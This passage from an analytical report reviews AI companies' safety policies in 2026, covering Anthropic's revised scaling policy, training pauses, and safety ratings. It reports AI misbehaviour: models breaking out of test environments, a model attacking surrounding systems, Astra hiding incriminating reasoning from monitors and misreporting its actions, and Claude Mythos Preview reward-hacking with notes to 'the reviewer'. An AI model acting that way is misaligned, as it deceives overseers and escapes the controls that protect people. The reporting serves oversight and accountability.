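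Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, though the old policy had always contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed assessment by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, traces how the exception grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But this was in a footnote, while the opening of the policy stated the commitment without any exception. The charge therefore seems fair as a criticism of the impression Anthropic gave and didn't correct, but less fair as a claim that it broke a strict commitment.

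Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was best. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

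They still have serious concerns. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger real, and they doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while defending deployment would have the same effect. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest it could at least have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain level of ability.

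Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the parts with the most effect are the risk reports, the roadmap and the points at which senior leaders or the board can veto a big advance. He also thinks the commitments on automated research fall short of the danger.

The change also weakened Anthropic's commitments most on automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for which Anthropic doesn't promise to make such a case. For a self-improving system, the affirmative case was the closest any of Anthropic's policies came to what Suleyman's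 pledge requires.

Still, the old threshold was not a very strong safeguard, because the company could decide for itself, on thin evidence, that its strict duty hadn't begun. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job rested mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's own employees.

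### The training pauses of 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training for safety reasons. The pauses followed the summer's break-ins.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
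| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's possible Critical hacking ability | Many workloads were still on hold on August 18 | Each workload had to meet the standard |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins by Claude models | Brief for internal tests; outside tests had resumed by August 31 | A classifier that blocks escapes, and a set of practices for outside testers |
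| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | The same | Several weeks, and longer for some | A similar classifier, with manual review in some cases |

Both companies continued much of their work. OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and used them to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards before starting the largest run. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Anthropic stopped only the training tasks it considered high-risk and had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work and neither was stopping.

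OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level, which for hacking means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing, and that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. But the halt was partial. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at Critical and paused only the internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced both that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

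OpenAI deserves credit for acting on early evidence when it could have waited for a firm finding before pausing anything. But a company that judges both whether to make that finding and whether its safeguards are adequate can delay the finding until the safeguards are ready. The strict halt then never has to apply before safeguards are ready, and outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were adequate in the weeks between the early evidence and the finding.

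Part of the case for release came from a test based on the July incident. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the hacking exercise and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56 percent of tests, and that Astra never did. Astra's result would be strong evidence if the model didn't know it was being tested. But Transformer, drawing on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, is much harder to monitor than earlier models, and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

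Later that month OpenAI held back a model altogether. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that Astra 6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding laziness when the task gets difficult. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, because the company withheld a finished product because of its behaviour. The decision applied to public release, though, and an unreleased model can still be useful inside the company.

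Anthropic's policy, by contrast, didn't require the company to stop anything, but it stopped some work anyway, as it had also done before the summer. Anthropic says that in February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the behavior began and changed the tasks that had caused it.

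In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than its checks could handle and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze it flagged faults in more than a tenth of the tasks in use, and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. These measures probably did more for alignment than a two-week stop would have, since they dealt with a likely cause of bad behaviour. But they didn't prevent the break-ins, and the company admits that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty tasks.

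OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, while its largest run was still on hold. The next day Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training for several weeks, probably including the days around that statement. Anthropic could say that it had paused particular tasks and not a whole training run, which is a real difference, but a reader who relied on its August 19 position would have been misled about what was happening inside the company.

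### After Anthropic met its own threshold

The new policy faced its first serious test on November 10, when Anthropic said in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Two days later, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He also compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In early November, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it reported that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded it.

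So securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, made the change visible before the safety policy did. The filing doesn't specify which future models the finding depends on, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner adds that METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't check the main evidence for the finding.

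What Anthropic did next was modest. It said that it was still assessing the data, was "evaluating the implications", and would publish more. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, the version from July was still in force. The policy lists five kinds of work for this threshold, and the company's own updates show how far it had got:

| Planned work | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
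| Ambitious security research | Anthropic says it broadly achieved two projects, a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a check that outputs come from the right weights. It gave less attention to matching physical security |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for trouble | Target date of January 1, 2027 |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Now part of its routine assessments, but it retired the broader goal in October |
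| In-house attackers who beat the public at finding ways around safeguards | Completed ahead of schedule |
| Risk reports with outside review | Most recent report in August; METR reviewed two sections |

The in-house attack system is the clearest success. Anthropic compared it with paid outside hackers on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the public contests had taken weeks or months.

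The central records matter more for self-improvement, because they are meant to show whether a model has interfered with its successor. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that it might reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have finished most of its goals by then. It reached the threshold before 2027, ahead of the target date for the records. Nothing in the policy requires research to wait for the records, so a delay in completing them wouldn't delay the successor.

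The basis of the finding may also delay a required outside review. Anthropic must get one for a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold. But the day before the filing, Anthropic said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. If the company as a whole has reached the threshold but none of its models has, it isn't clear when a review is required. Anthropic has invited METR to do a review anyway, so this ambiguity may make little practical difference this time.

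Anthropic has also set two policy goals with deadlines. By December 15, it plans to propose how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies. By January 15, it plans to publish options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic says that speed itself could become an important risk. These would be proposals for governments, and wouldn't slow Anthropic down unless someone adopted them.

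### What the ratings measure

Few people have time to compare all these documents, so several organizations publish ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute's staff collect public information and companies' questionnaire answers and sort them into 35 indicators across six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then grades each company from A to F in each area, and the overall grade is an average.

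In the index's December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got grades in the D range. The index didn't grade Microsoft. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers whether it has a credible plan for controlling systems smarter than people. The existential safety grades are more relevant to Suleyman's pledge than the overall grades, because a company can raise its average by sharing more information without getting any closer to showing that a superintelligent system is aligned.

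SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses how well companies, on paper, identify, analyse and reduce risks and organize responsibility for them. The study of twelve safety frameworks by Stelling, Murray and colleagues applies this approach with 65 criteria. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52 percent, so the low scores don't just reflect a few careless companies. Besides the missing limits on risk, the study found that companies generally failed to state the level of AI ability at which they would pause development.

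When a grade is based on a company's published framework, anyone can check it against the text, and vague wording lowers the score before anything has gone wrong. But two companies with the same framework would get the same score even if one followed it and the other ignored it. Ratings of the text would also have been a poor guide to companies' conduct in much of 2026. Anthropic weakened its promise in February and then paused work that the promise no longer covered, while OpenAI kept a strict rule and applied it in part. The Future of Life Institute's index does assess some conduct, such as how models behave on safety benchmarks, but its December 2025 grades came before all of these events.

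A rating of a company's conduct could start with its dated promises and record whether it met, moved or dropped each one. This is fairly easy for Anthropic's roadmap because the company keeps an archive of old goals. By a rough count, Anthropic had closed six goals by October 19. It considers five achieved, including one whose deadline it moved from May to September. It retired the sixth, on alignment, after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. That is a respectable record for goals the company never called binding, but Anthropic assessed its own results. A rater would have to see the prototypes to know whether "broadly achieved" was a fair description of the security work.
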